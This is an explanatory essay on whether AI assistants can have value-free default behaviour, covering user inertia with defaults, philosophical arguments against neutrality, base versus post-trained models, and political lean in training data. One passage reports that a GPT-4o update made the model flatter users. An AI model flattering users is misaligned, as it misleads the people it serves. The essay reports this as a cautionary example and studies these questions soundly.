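# Neutral baselines for AI assistants and the values each one embeds

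## What a neutral baseline for an AI assistant would have to be

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Nearly every request leaves some choices to the assistant, such as how long the answer should be, which considerations count, and which sources to trust on a disputed point. A neutral baseline is a rule that would settle these choices without adding any values. People who distrust the politics or morals of AI companies have proposed several very different baselines. Some would have the assistant decline to answer, some would have it imitate the public, and some would return to the software as it was before anyone trained it to be helpful.

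### Defaults, and how many people they reach

A default is what an assistant does when neither the user nor the business deploying it (such as an airline using OpenAI's software for customer service) has given a relevant instruction. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Its defaults for tone and style can shift with the conversation, so a joking user gets joking replies, but its defaults of truthfulness and objectivity hold until somebody explicitly asks for something else. A separate set of hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, applies whatever anyone asks.

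A user who dislikes a default can in principle change it, but few people change defaults of any kind. Spool (2011), in *Do users change their settings?*, described an experiment from the early days of personal computers, in which several hundred people sent in their settings files for Microsoft Word. Fewer than 5% had changed any of the more than 150 settings. That version of Word came with automatic saving turned off, and the users whom Spool's team interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a reason. In fact, a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros as a stopgap, zero meant "off", and nobody ever told him the real values. The sample consisted of volunteers and the software is decades old. Still, the case shows that a default nobody thought about can affect whether people's work is safe, and that users can mistake it for a recommendation.

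More recent figures also suggest that few users change the default model. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disclosed that the share of free users who used a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and among subscribers to the paid Plus plan from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025), a software developer, read the low starting figures as a sign of how few people had used the old model menu. Daily shares understate how many people ever opened that menu, though 7% of paying customers is still low. Outside software, a team at Columbia Business School pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. Preselecting an option shifted choices by an average of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a person from the middle of a group to the edge of its top quarter, but the effect varied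 widely between studies.

People may keep a default because they like it, not only out of inertia. In the American antitrust case over Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta drew on evidence that most consumers do not know that Google is their default or that they can change it, as Tech Policy Press' *Google Search Antitrust Ruling Is a Triumph for Behavioral Economics* recounts. Reason Foundation's *Default settings don't drive search engine queries* objects to the weight the court put on 80% of Microsoft Edge users searching with Microsoft's Bing. The court rejected the suggestion that these users are simply loyal to Microsoft. This dispute matters less for an assistant than it did for Google, because users receive whatever the default produces, whether they like it or just never change it. A bigger caveat is that none of these findings concerns how chatbots handle contested questions.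 Changing a chatbot's behaviour can also take a single sentence, which is less trouble than a settings menu, though a user has to notice a choice before overriding it.

Scale adds to the difficulty. By July 2025 around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*, and they were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If one message in a thousand touched on a matter that divides people, one company's defaults would shape 2.5 million such answers every day. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* shows that more than half of active users mainly use a language other than English. One decision can also change the answers for many users at once. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced that a different model would become the default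 for everyone on the Free and Go plans within the week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, concedes that "a single default can't capture every preference," and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a similar caveat about its own defaults.

### How developers make an assistant

Developers first train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with what followed in the text and adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation slightly more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers call the result a base model, which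 is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that a model also inherits normative content, meaning standards of what is good, relevant or acceptable, from its training text.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, which teach it to respond to questions and requests. They also generate several answers to the same request, have people or other models judge which is better, and adjust the network to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Often a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict those judgements and scores answers in large numbers. The judges need a standard for what counts as better, and companies now write much of it down. Anthropic says that one such document, *Claude's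 Constitution*, "directly shapes Claude's behavior". OpenAI starts from its Model Spec and adds users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It explained this in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), after an update that relied too heavily on short-term feedback had made the model flatter users.

A model's behavior can differ from what its company has written down. OpenAI measured its models' compliance with its Model Spec at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. A default therefore results from many decisions, some deliberate and some not. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) traces a chatbot's personality to the choice of training text, the later training, the governing documents, and the standing instructions a company puts before each conversation (the system prompt). Anyone who proposes a neutral baseline is proposing a way to make those decisions.

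### Baselines and contestable stances

A baseline is a proposed rule for what an assistant should do when nobody has told it otherwise, meant as a value-free starting point. It may differ from a product's default, which is what the assistant actually does in that case.

To be neutral, a baseline would have to avoid every contestable stance. A contestable stance is a choice between possible responses that the user did not make and that reasonable people reject because of their values. An assistant that writes the case against abortion at a user's request takes no such stance, because the user chose the side. Neither does an assistant that gives seven times eight as 56, because nobody objects to that answer on grounds of value. Leaving out an argument or declining to reply can be a contestable stance, even though neither states an opinion.

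"Reasonable" is the loosest word in the definition. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the American philosopher John Rawls, who supplied much of this debate's vocabulary, left the word vague on purpose. A workable reading is that an objection is reasonable if a person could know all the relevant facts and still hold it.

### Four senses of neutrality

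A referee with no preference about who wins takes charge of a football match between a big, heavy team and a small, quick one. She announces that she will allow hard tackles, and she allows them for both teams alike. The heavy team wins easily. Its supporters praise her for letting the game flow, but the small team's supporters are furious.

The referee had neutrality of aim, because she did not intend to favour anybody, and neutrality of treatment, because she applied the same rule to both teams. She did not achieve neutrality of effect, which means leaving no side better or worse off than before, or neutrality of reception, which means that people on opposed sides accept a decision equally. She could have evened out the effect by penalising only the heavy team's tackles, but then the teams would have played under different rules. Penalising every tackle by either team would have helped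 the quick team. It is also unclear what "before" would mean here, since the match had no earlier score to preserve.

Aim is the easiest of the four for assistants to claim. Rawls applied it to the state, which was to do nothing intended to promote one comprehensive doctrine (roughly, one view of right and wrong and of how to live) over another, and Fisher and colleagues extend the principle to AI developers. A developer may sincerely satisfy it without being able to show this, because outsiders cannot observe intentions. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) notes that impact is hard to measure too. Treatment is easier to check from outside, because anyone can send an assistant two requests that differ only in the side they take and compare the replies.

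Neutrality of effect causes the most trouble. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), Rawls held that procedural neutrality (following an impartial procedure), neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect could not all hold together, and he gave up on neutrality of effect. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) gives a reason specific to AI. He argues that developers could train a model to leave voting intentions unchanged, but that it might hide crucial information, or even lie, to stop people from changing their minds, even when they should. He describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter and colleagues had people discuss politics with several models. The experimenters asked the models to include their "own subjective thoughts" but did not tell them to persuade anyone. People of every political orientation became more likely to say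 they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. This clearly fails neutrality of effect, but Stray does not count it as bias on its own, because it matters whether good arguments moved people or whether the models left out something important.

Stray bases his own proposal on reception. He would ask people on each side of a debate whether an answer fairly includes their view, and look for the answer that both sides approve at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible. Equal rates alone are not enough, because an answer that only 5% of each side approves is perfectly neutral in reception but useless.

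Many disputes about biased AI conflate two of these senses. If a critic points out that an assistant shifted votes and the company replies that it applied the same rule to everyone, both can be right.

### The proposed baselines

Many philosophers deny that any default can be value-free. Supporters of a neutral baseline think at least one of the following rules is value-free, or close to it.

- Developers leave out post-training and offer the raw output of the pretrained model.
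- The assistant refuses to answer whenever a request touches a contested matter.
- The assistant states the facts and leaves every judgement of value to the user.
- The assistant sets out both sides and endorses neither.
- The assistant does literally what the user's words ask for.
- The assistant answers as an average person would.
- The assistant gives each answer as often as a population holds it, so that a view with 30% support turns up in 30% of replies.

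People who give up on a strict baseline often settle for even-handedness, which is a matter of degree. It means engaging opposing sides with equal depth, quality and willingness.

### Three test requests

"Should abortion be legal?" is a hard case. Two people can agree on all the relevant medical and legal facts and still give opposite answers, because they disagree about the moral standing of the fetus and about what a state may demand of a pregnant woman. The request is also ambiguous, since the user may want a verdict, the arguments, or an account of the law where they live.

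"Did human activity cause most of the recent global warming?" is different because it has a factual answer, which is yes. The scientific evidence for this is very strong, yet in some countries the answer people hope to hear depends on how they vote. An assistant that follows a rule of avoiding whatever divides political parties will therefore treat this question like the request about abortion. If its rule is to separate fact from value, it will treat the two differently.

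An assistant asked to "plan a week of dinners for my family" has to choose foods the user hasn't specified, even though the request seems apolitical. Salmon twice a week may be too expensive for some families. Someone has to decide how to weigh health against what the children will eat. Observant Muslim and Jewish households don't eat pork, many Hindu households don't eat beef, and a sauce made with wine may also be unacceptable. For some people, whether to serve meat at all is a serious moral question about the treatment of animals. The assistant could ask about these things before it plans, but it would still have to choose which questions to ask. Most people would expect a question about allergies, and fewer would expect one about the ethics of eating chicken.

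Somebody always chooses the default, as real menus show. *Defaults Are Not the Same*, by Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, describes how Disney World changed its standard children's meals, replacing soda with juice and french fries with fruit and vegetables. A parent might welcome the change or resent the nudge, but the soda and fries were also a default, and going back to them would not have made the menu neutral.

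Two questions therefore apply to every baseline: whether it settles a contested matter that the user left open and, if so, whether that choice is easier to defend than those the alternatives would impose. A meal plan with chicken on Tuesday takes a contestable stance under the definition above, since the user never asked for chicken and a vegetarian may reject it on moral grounds. But the user can see the chicken in the plan and remove it by typing "no meat", which makes the choice easier to defend. An answer about abortion that omits one side's best argument is harder to defend, because a reader who has never met the argument has no reason to ask for it.

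## Why many philosophers hold that no default is free of values

Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether a government can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Patten writes in *Liberal Neutrality* that neutrality was briefly in favour in the 1970s and 1980s, and that a near-consensus then formed against it, even among liberals. A short version of the case against it also applies to AI assistants.

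1. An assistant has to do something with every request, and staying silent is one of the things it can do.
2. For some requests, every available response serves one contested value at the expense of another.
3. A rule that picks one of those responses therefore ranks the values, at least for that request.
4. So no rule that covers every request is free of values.

The conclusion that no default rule is free of values requires only one request with no value-free answer. Nearly all other requests could still have perfectly neutral answers, and some rules could still be better than others.

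### Doing nothing

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the dishes affects what people eat. She can put the fruit first because it is healthy, put the most profitable dish first, or arrange the dishes at random, but they have to go in some order. An AI assistant likewise has to respond to each message in some way, and even an empty reply affects the user, who must look elsewhere or give up.

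Many people feel that someone who stays out of a quarrel has not taken a side. Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, tested this intuition in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) with an example about a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, which Iwasa (2010) examines at length in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*. Suppose Uruguay, which had no dealings with either country, could have sold a commodity that both could use but only one was short of. If failing to sell counts as hindering the country with the shortage, Uruguay was not neutral when it stayed out. But if it had begun to supply one army after the fighting started, most people would say that it had broken its neutrality. The philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that both countries went to war with rational expectations about who would supply them, and that these expectations determine what counts as neutral. Iwasa answers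 that rational expectations vary with people's assumptions, so they do not always identify the neutral course.

Sadurski has the stronger argument about Uruguay, since few armies plan around a distant country they have never traded with. But his test counts against a silent assistant. People open ChatGPT to get answers, so a refusal on one subject looks more like a pharmacist who stocks every drug except one than like Uruguay.

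Iwasa also repeats the philosopher Alan Montefiore's example of a father whose two children each ask him to take their side. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out or helps both equally. Raz concluded that a father who stays out may be neutral and still be unfair to the younger child, so neutrality is not always worth having. Fisher and colleagues, citing Iwasa, draw the stronger conclusion that inaction favours the stronger side and so cannot be neutral. They use "neutral" in a different sense from Raz. The father treats his children alike, but his choice affects them unequally. An assistant that declines to discuss an election likewise treats the candidates alike, but it leaves the better-funded campaign's advertising unanswered.

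### The missing midpoint

When a user asks whether abortion should be legal, an assistant that gives a verdict takes a side. Setting out the arguments presents the question as open, though committed people on both sides consider it closed. Describing the law may leave the impression that the law settles the moral question, and declining to answer withholds help from someone who may have a decision to make.

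An answer halfway between the camps is rarely neutral, as Iwasa shows with simple arithmetic. If two people want different amounts of some good, −4 and 6 on a numerical scale, the state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is five units from each. Then a third person arrives who wants 1. The average of the three wishes is still 1, but supplying that amount gives the third person everything he wants and leaves the others five units away. Since 1 is the only amount equally far from −4 and 6, no amount is equally far from all three wishes. The third person corresponds to a political moderate, and Fisher and colleagues point out that a moderate view is also a political position.

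According to Iwasa, the state can approach neutrality by moving far from what everyone wants, for example by supplying 1,000. The three people are then 1,004, 994 and 999 units from what they want. These distances are nearly equal in proportion, although the gap between the best and worst served has grown from five units to ten. But nobody wants 1,000. An assistant can likewise come close to neutrality by giving a reply too vague for anyone to use.

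This arithmetic assumes a single scale, but an answer in words can vary in many ways at once. Three points on a flat map have a spot equally far from all of them unless they are in a row, whereas three points on a line have no such spot on that line. With four points on a map, there is usually no such spot either. Answers that can vary in more ways therefore allow more compromises, but a default has to serve millions of people. Iwasa notes that those people also disagree about how much weight each good deserves, and that some goods may not be measurable.

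### Ranking values by accident

It is less obvious that a rule for picking a response must rank the values at stake. The programmer who set Microsoft Word's defaults to zero, which turned off automatic saving, did not consciously rank any values, but he exposed users to the same risk of losing their documents as if he had judged that risk acceptable.

Answering at random would have a similar problem. If an assistant answered yes or no to the abortion question with equal odds, somebody would still have chosen the two possible answers. A person who thinks abortion is killing, or that banning it is oppression, would not accept that the right answer should be given only half the time.

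So a rule's effects on people can rank some values above others even when its author didn't intend that. This is enough to show that every baseline involves a contestable stance somewhere, because a response can be contestable whatever the motive behind it. The argument still allows for a rule that is neutral in aim or in treatment.

### What survives the argument

Rawls, who gave up neutrality of effect, used the example of a religion that can survive only by controlling the state and suppressing its rivals. It will die out in a society with basic liberties, although nobody has set out to destroy it. He also considered religious sects that want to live apart from the modern world. He would still require their children to learn that leaving the religion is not a crime, and he accepted that such lessons might draw some of them towards a liberal outlook. Rawls granted that the word "neutral"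 may not fit an arrangement with these results. He thought the important question was whether the arrangement was just to the people concerned.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* observe that defenders of state neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, and point to an argument by Wall (2001) that they do so too quickly. The argument that neutrality of effect is impossible thus mostly refutes a position that these defenders do not hold. They also applied neutrality more narrowly than a baseline for an assistant would. Rawls, as *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* notes, applied it only to constitutional matters and basic principles of justice, not to everyday choices such as what to have for dinner.

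A default can still be neutral in its aim, but this kind of neutrality rules out very little. Patten imagines legislators who make one religion official because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority, without knowing or caring whether the religion is true. They do not aim to promote the faith for its own sake, yet an official church is a clear case of taking sides. An AI company could similarly have its assistant leave out whichever arguments draw the most complaints. The company would intend only to receive fewer complaints, but unpopular views would disappear from the answers.

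Patten prefers neutrality of treatment, which can leave one side worse off, as the referee's rule on tackles can. In his view, a local authority meets this standard if it opens a field to any team sport, even if too few residents want to play cricket to ever hold a match.

The parallel with an assistant is less exact. Suppose an assistant is equally willing to argue for a popular position and an obscure one, but argues worse for the obscure one because its training text contained fewer good arguments for it. Whether it treats the two positions equally depends on whether one counts its willingness to argue or the quality of its arguments. Patten acknowledges that his view needs a way to measure what the state puts in separately from what comes out. He also holds that the state owes no neutrality to ways of life that are hostile to other people's freedom to live as they choose, and that weightier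 considerations can override neutrality even where the state owes it. Someone has to decide which ways of life are excluded, and the people who live by them will dispute that decision.

### Neutral reasons for being neutral

A rule that treats everyone alike still needs a justification, and that justification may not be neutral. The American philosopher Charles Larmore made this criticism of John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century defender of individual liberty. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* explains that Larmore accepted that Mill's principles about when the law may interfere with people are neutral between ways of life. But Mill defended those principles by appealing to the value of individuality, which reasonable people can reject. Larmore wanted the justification to be neutral too, so that people could accept the principles without sharing a controversial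 view of the good life.

Iwasa doubts that anyone can justify political decisions neutrally, and quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry in support. Perry argued that any way of justifying political decisions belongs to a particular conception of politics, and that theocrats and Stalinists have conceptions of their own. Larmore's approach relies on shared principles, so it favours people whose main beliefs are those principles over people who put, say, scripture first. Fisher and colleagues observe that the idea of political neutrality affirms values such as tolerance and civility.

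Patten sees no problem with defending neutrality for reasons that are not neutral, since people are often neutral for such reasons. The United States, for example, might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. His own defence of neutrality starts from an openly liberal value, a fair opportunity for people to live by their own ideas of the good. This is a convincing defence, but it doesn't help a developer who advertises an assistant without values, because the developer must say which value the neutrality serves. That value also affects what the assistant should do. *Neutrality, Political* argues that whether the principle requires neutral intentions or equal impact must depend on the deeper values that justify it.

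### The argument applied to AI

Fisher and colleagues add a technical premise to the philosophical ones. A model's training text, and the people who rate its answers during post-training, may favour one side, often without anyone intending it. A model's wording is also partly random, so a model that is balanced on average could still give a particular person a one-sided answer.

The philosophical argument would apply even to a perfectly engineered machine, but better data and training could weaken the technical premise. Fisher and colleagues describe the complete removal of bias as an unsolved research challenge. Engineers also cannot tell how much bias is left until somebody has defined an unbiased answer.

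Since they think full neutrality is out of reach, Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways of approximating it, at three levels:

- The output level concerns a single response. The techniques are refusal, avoidance, reasonable pluralism and output transparency.
- The system level concerns how one AI system behaves across all its requests. The techniques are uniform neutrality, reflective neutrality and system transparency.
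- The ecosystem level concerns all the AI systems in use. The technique is neutrality through diversity.

An assistant can do well in a single response but badly across several. Refusing to joke about a party leader is harmless on its own, but becomes one-sided if the assistant jokes about the rival party's leader. Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control, and none does well on all five. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the claim that every response to a contested question involves a trade-off.

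Fisher and colleagues' test of several models also shows how deciding which technique suits which question brings in values. They decided that models should answer questions about the rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights directly, but should give a range of reasonable views on questions of political opinion. By that standard, GPT-4o did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the questions about rights. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of them directly, whereas Claude gave several viewpoints on 68.8% and avoided another 16.7%. Both models are now old, and GPT-4o did the labelling. In a small check, people agreed with its labels only 75% of the time. But even with perfect labels, a reader who thinks that some of those rights are open to debate would rank the two models the other way round. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their list of desired answers is subjective.

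### Degrees of neutrality

If no rule is neutral, the word "neutral" might seem useless. An assistant that inserted a campaign slogan into every recipe and one that carefully treated both sides of every dispute would both fail to be neutral, and people need a way to describe the difference between them. Patten makes a similar objection to neutrality of effect. By his reckoning, almost no policy is neutral in that sense, not even the legal protection of basic liberties.

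Fisher and colleagues rely on Raz here, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa, however, reads the same book as arguing that a state can neither achieve nor even approximate neutrality. These readings may be compatible, because neutrality could come in degrees and still be impossible to measure if people disagreed about where to measure from. Iwasa takes an argument of this kind from Raz. To say whether somebody has helped or hindered a party, one has to compare the party's position with some other situation. Several situations could always serve for this comparison, they lead to conflicting verdicts, and there are no rational grounds for preferring one.

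That argument seems too strong, because different points of comparison often give the same result. On almost any of them, an assistant that writes campaign speeches for one party and refuses the other is less neutral than one that writes for both. It is much harder to say whether refusing both parties is more neutral than writing for both. A party with no money for speechwriters would gain from the free help, while a party with plenty of speechwriters would prefer that nobody got any. So some pairs of assistants can be ranked by neutrality, but probably not all.

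### Neutrality as part of a job

Judges apply laws they would have voted against, and civil servants work for one government and then for its opponents. These people have values, but their restraint is real, and a judge who decides cases to favor her own party has failed to show the restraint that other judges manage. Developers have borrowed several such roles to describe how an assistant should behave.

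A judge applies a statute and a civil servant serves a minister, so somebody with a recognised right to decide has already settled much of the disagreement about values. An assistant often has no such decision to follow, for example when a stranger asks it about abortion.

Other neutral professions have had to choose their own values. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stays out of political controversies to protect its moral force. The ICRC's *The theory and practice of neutrality* quotes the view that nobody can champion justice and charity at once, and that the organisation long ago chose charity. In 1998 Emma Bonino, then the European commissioner for humanitarian affairs, doubted that neutrality was still possible or "ethically just". Teachers face a similar difficulty over gross violations of human rights. *Teaching Political Philosophy and Academic Neutrality* (de-Shalit,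 2005) argues that lecturers should be impartial without being neutral.

The University of Chicago's Kalven Report (1967) is among the best-known defences of neutrality as a role. A faculty committee under the law professor Harry Kalven wrote it during the Vietnam War, when universities were under pressure to take political positions. It argued that a university should be a home for critics without acting as a critic itself, since an official position would put pressure on members who disagreed. The committee allowed exceptions, notably for threats to free inquiry. The rule has real content, because anyone can check whether the university has issued a statement, but its justification depends on valuing free inquiry, which is not a neutral position.

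The comparison with an assistant fails in one respect, because a university's historians can still write and speak about a war when the university says nothing, but a user gets nothing from an assistant that stays silent.

Mediators are a closer match, since they have to keep the conversation going. For *Practice and Paradox*, Cobb and Rifkin (1991) interviewed mediators and studied recordings of their sessions. The mediators understood neutrality as freedom from bias and equal distance from both parties. In the sessions, however, whoever spoke first tended to set the terms for the rest. The other person ended up answering accusations instead of giving their own account, and the mediators' questions and summaries often reinforced this. A mediator could sincerely try to be neutral and still help the first speaker. Cobb and Rifkin wanted mediators to keep aiming for neutrality, and to work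 actively at opening up the first story so that the other person could tell a different one.

An assistant asked for advice about a quarrel between flatmates usually hears only one side. Accepting the user's account puts the absent flatmate at a disadvantage, while questioning it means making part of the flatmate's case, which the user never asked the assistant to do.

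## The raw output of a pretrained model

Judges and mediators have values and try to restrain them, but the simplest proposal for a neutral assistant is never to give it values. Companies instil their preferences mostly during post-training. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), Anthropic uses this stage to make an assistant's answers "better align with our preferences". In the paper's examples, the company rewards helpful, accurate and thoughtful answers. These preferences are mild, but they are still the company's. A developer who skipped post-training would be left with the base model. Any views it expressed would come from the millions of people who wrote its training text. Nobody at the company would have chosen those views, so the developer would have neutrality of aim.

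Some evidence suggests that post-training adds bias, so leaving it out looks like the natural cure. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put the same policy questions to base models and to the assistants built from them. They concluded that post-training had "introduced or substantially amplified" the assistants' lean towards the Democrats. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes similar research on hiring, in which post-trained models favoured female and Black applicants and marked down applicants with disabilities, while base models showed much weaker effects.

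### Continuing a document

A base model only continues text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model made by Meta. The model correctly completed "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then named the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

Suppose somebody gives a base model the question "Should abortion be legal?" in three different settings. The continuations here are illustrations, not measurements.

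- The question is the title of a forum thread, with a username beneath it. The likely continuation is a blunt personal opinion, followed by a reply from someone who disagrees. A board for Catholic parents and a board for medical students would probably open with different opinions.
- The question follows the words "Exercise 4" in a textbook. The likely continuation is "Discuss, with reference to at least two philosophers", or simply Exercise 5.
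- The question stands on a leaflet, under a party's slogan and an election date. The likely continuation is a confident yes or a confident no, depending on the party.

All three continuations are raw output, and none is more genuine than the others. Giving the model only the question doesn't help much, because it then continues the kind of document in which that question usually appears by itself. Context also affects answers to factual questions. If "Did human activity cause most of the recent global warming?" heads a page that looks like a climate sceptic's newsletter, the most likely next sentence is a false answer.

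In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and tuned versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The base model completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". It completed "Medicare for All would", about a plan for universal public health insurance, with "be a disaster for the American people". The same model produced a progressive line and a conservative one, probably because each opening resembles one camp's writing more than the other's. After "The ACLU fights for", which refers to a civil liberties group, the base model continued in the group's voice. The tuned version called abortion a complex topic and listed arguments for and against. The two versions hardly differed on the best way to cook a steak.

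Marks and colleagues explain such behaviour with what they call the persona selection model. During pre-training, a network has to predict text by every kind of author, and doing this well requires modelling what each author knows and wants. Continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Barack Obama. The network so learns to simulate a vast range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't present the idea as new, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains, but the part about pre-training fits Tam's examples well. On this account, asking for a base model's own view of abortion is like asking for a novel's view, since each character may have one and someone has to specify the character.

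Anyone who wants to chat with a base model has to supply the assistant character. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 method that places fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that another helpful reply becomes the most likely continuation. This avoids post-training, but someone still has to write the conversations. If the assistant in them sets out both sides of a dispute, the model will probably do the same when asked about abortion, and its answer will then reflect the company's preferences through the prompt instead of through training.

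The answer also depends on a software setting called temperature, which governs how the software picks among the possible next words. Suppose that after "Abortion should be" the network gives "legal" a probability of 60% and "illegal" 40%. At temperature 1 the software follows these odds. At temperature 0 it always picks the more likely word, so it would answer "legal" every time. At other temperatures it raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. "Legal" would get 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and 55% at a temperature of 2. Temperature 1 best fits the description "raw", since it leaves the odds unchanged. But a person who asks only once at that setting sees one answer and can't tell that the other was possible.

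### Choices made before training

AI companies select the text they train a model on, although the case for the raw model assumes that this text is an unedited record of what people wrote. Companies gather and filter 10 to 20 times more data than they use, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Somebody decides which sites to copy, which languages to include and what counts as good writing. A filter that selects for text resembling an encyclopedia will keep more of what professors write and less of what people write in comment sections. Dropping the filter would also be a choice, because spam and copied advertisements would then outweigh much considered opinion.

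Some base models have absorbed earlier post-training through their training data. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that the developers of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model family, used their previous assistants to filter and balance the pre-training text, and to write some of it. Base models could therefore lose one of their advantages, which is their resistance to cues such as a suggested answer. In the same paper's tests, such cues swayed four of the five base models only 0.2% to 4% as often as they swayed the tuned versions.

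Marks and colleagues propose that developers supplement the pre-training text with invented stories about AIs that behave admirably, so that the later assistant has better examples to draw on. Anthropic has already trained on such stories in a stage between pre-training and post-training. If this becomes common, skipping post-training will no longer keep the developer's intentions out of the model.

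### State media in the training text

Governments also influence the text, and they don't need an AI company's cooperation. For *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues started with about 531,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset for training language models, for long passages that overlapped with these articles. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is only 1.64% of the Chinese documents but about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news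 sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still leave most of the material in.

To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, whose training data included little Chinese, and continued its pre-training on various Chinese texts, each time followed by ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had the same effect, but weaker. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

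Commercial models show a similar pattern. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions asked in Chinese and in English. Without knowing which was which, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance. The study also covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, asking in the local language instead of English tended to produce answers more favourable to the government. The Llama experiment shows that the mechanism works, but the result across countries is a correlation, and companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect in ChatGPT or Claude comes from state media.

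Part of the reason is that publishers of high-quality text increasingly restrict access to it, while governments give theirs away. A base model therefore learns from text that people left free to copy. The officials who scripted those articles had a political aim, even if the model's developer had none, and a reader of the model's answer can't see the officials' involvement.

### Left-leaning data and centrist base models

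Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined text used to train three open model families (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). They took between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets, four for pre-training and two for post-training. Two language models labelled each document left, right or neutral. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents took a political side, and among those, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. In the two post-training datasets, left-leaning documents were 4.46 and 6.28 times as common.

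The same team had the models respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, 2,160 times each in varied wordings. They compared the models' stances on eight policy issues with the stances in the training text and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 before any post-training, which suggests that a raw model picks up the political lean of its training text.

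Aldahoul and colleagues, by contrast, found that the base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 scored near voters who favour neither party. Their scale was built from American voters' answers to a large survey, and strong Democrats averaged about −3 on it in 2022. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B also scored near the neutral voters on the 2024 questions, but on the 2022 questions it scored −1.73, between the weak and the strong Democrats. The tuned versions of all three scored near the strong Democrats, at around −2.75 on the 2022 questions. Qwen moved furthest, by 3.4 points, and Llama least, by 1.0.

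Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, saw the same pattern in older models. They put 89 political statements to eleven models in 30 ways, three times each, for a total of 88,110 answers. The four base models scored around zero, and tuning moved every open model family to the left.

Both sets of results can be right, because a score of zero doesn't have to mean balance. Faulborn and colleagues take the share of right-leaning statements that a model agrees with, minus the share it disagrees with. They subtract the same figure for left-leaning statements and halve the result. A model would score zero if it gave a carefully neutral reply to everything, but also if it agreed with every statement, since its agreement with the right would cancel out its agreement with the left. A model that answered at random would also score about zero.

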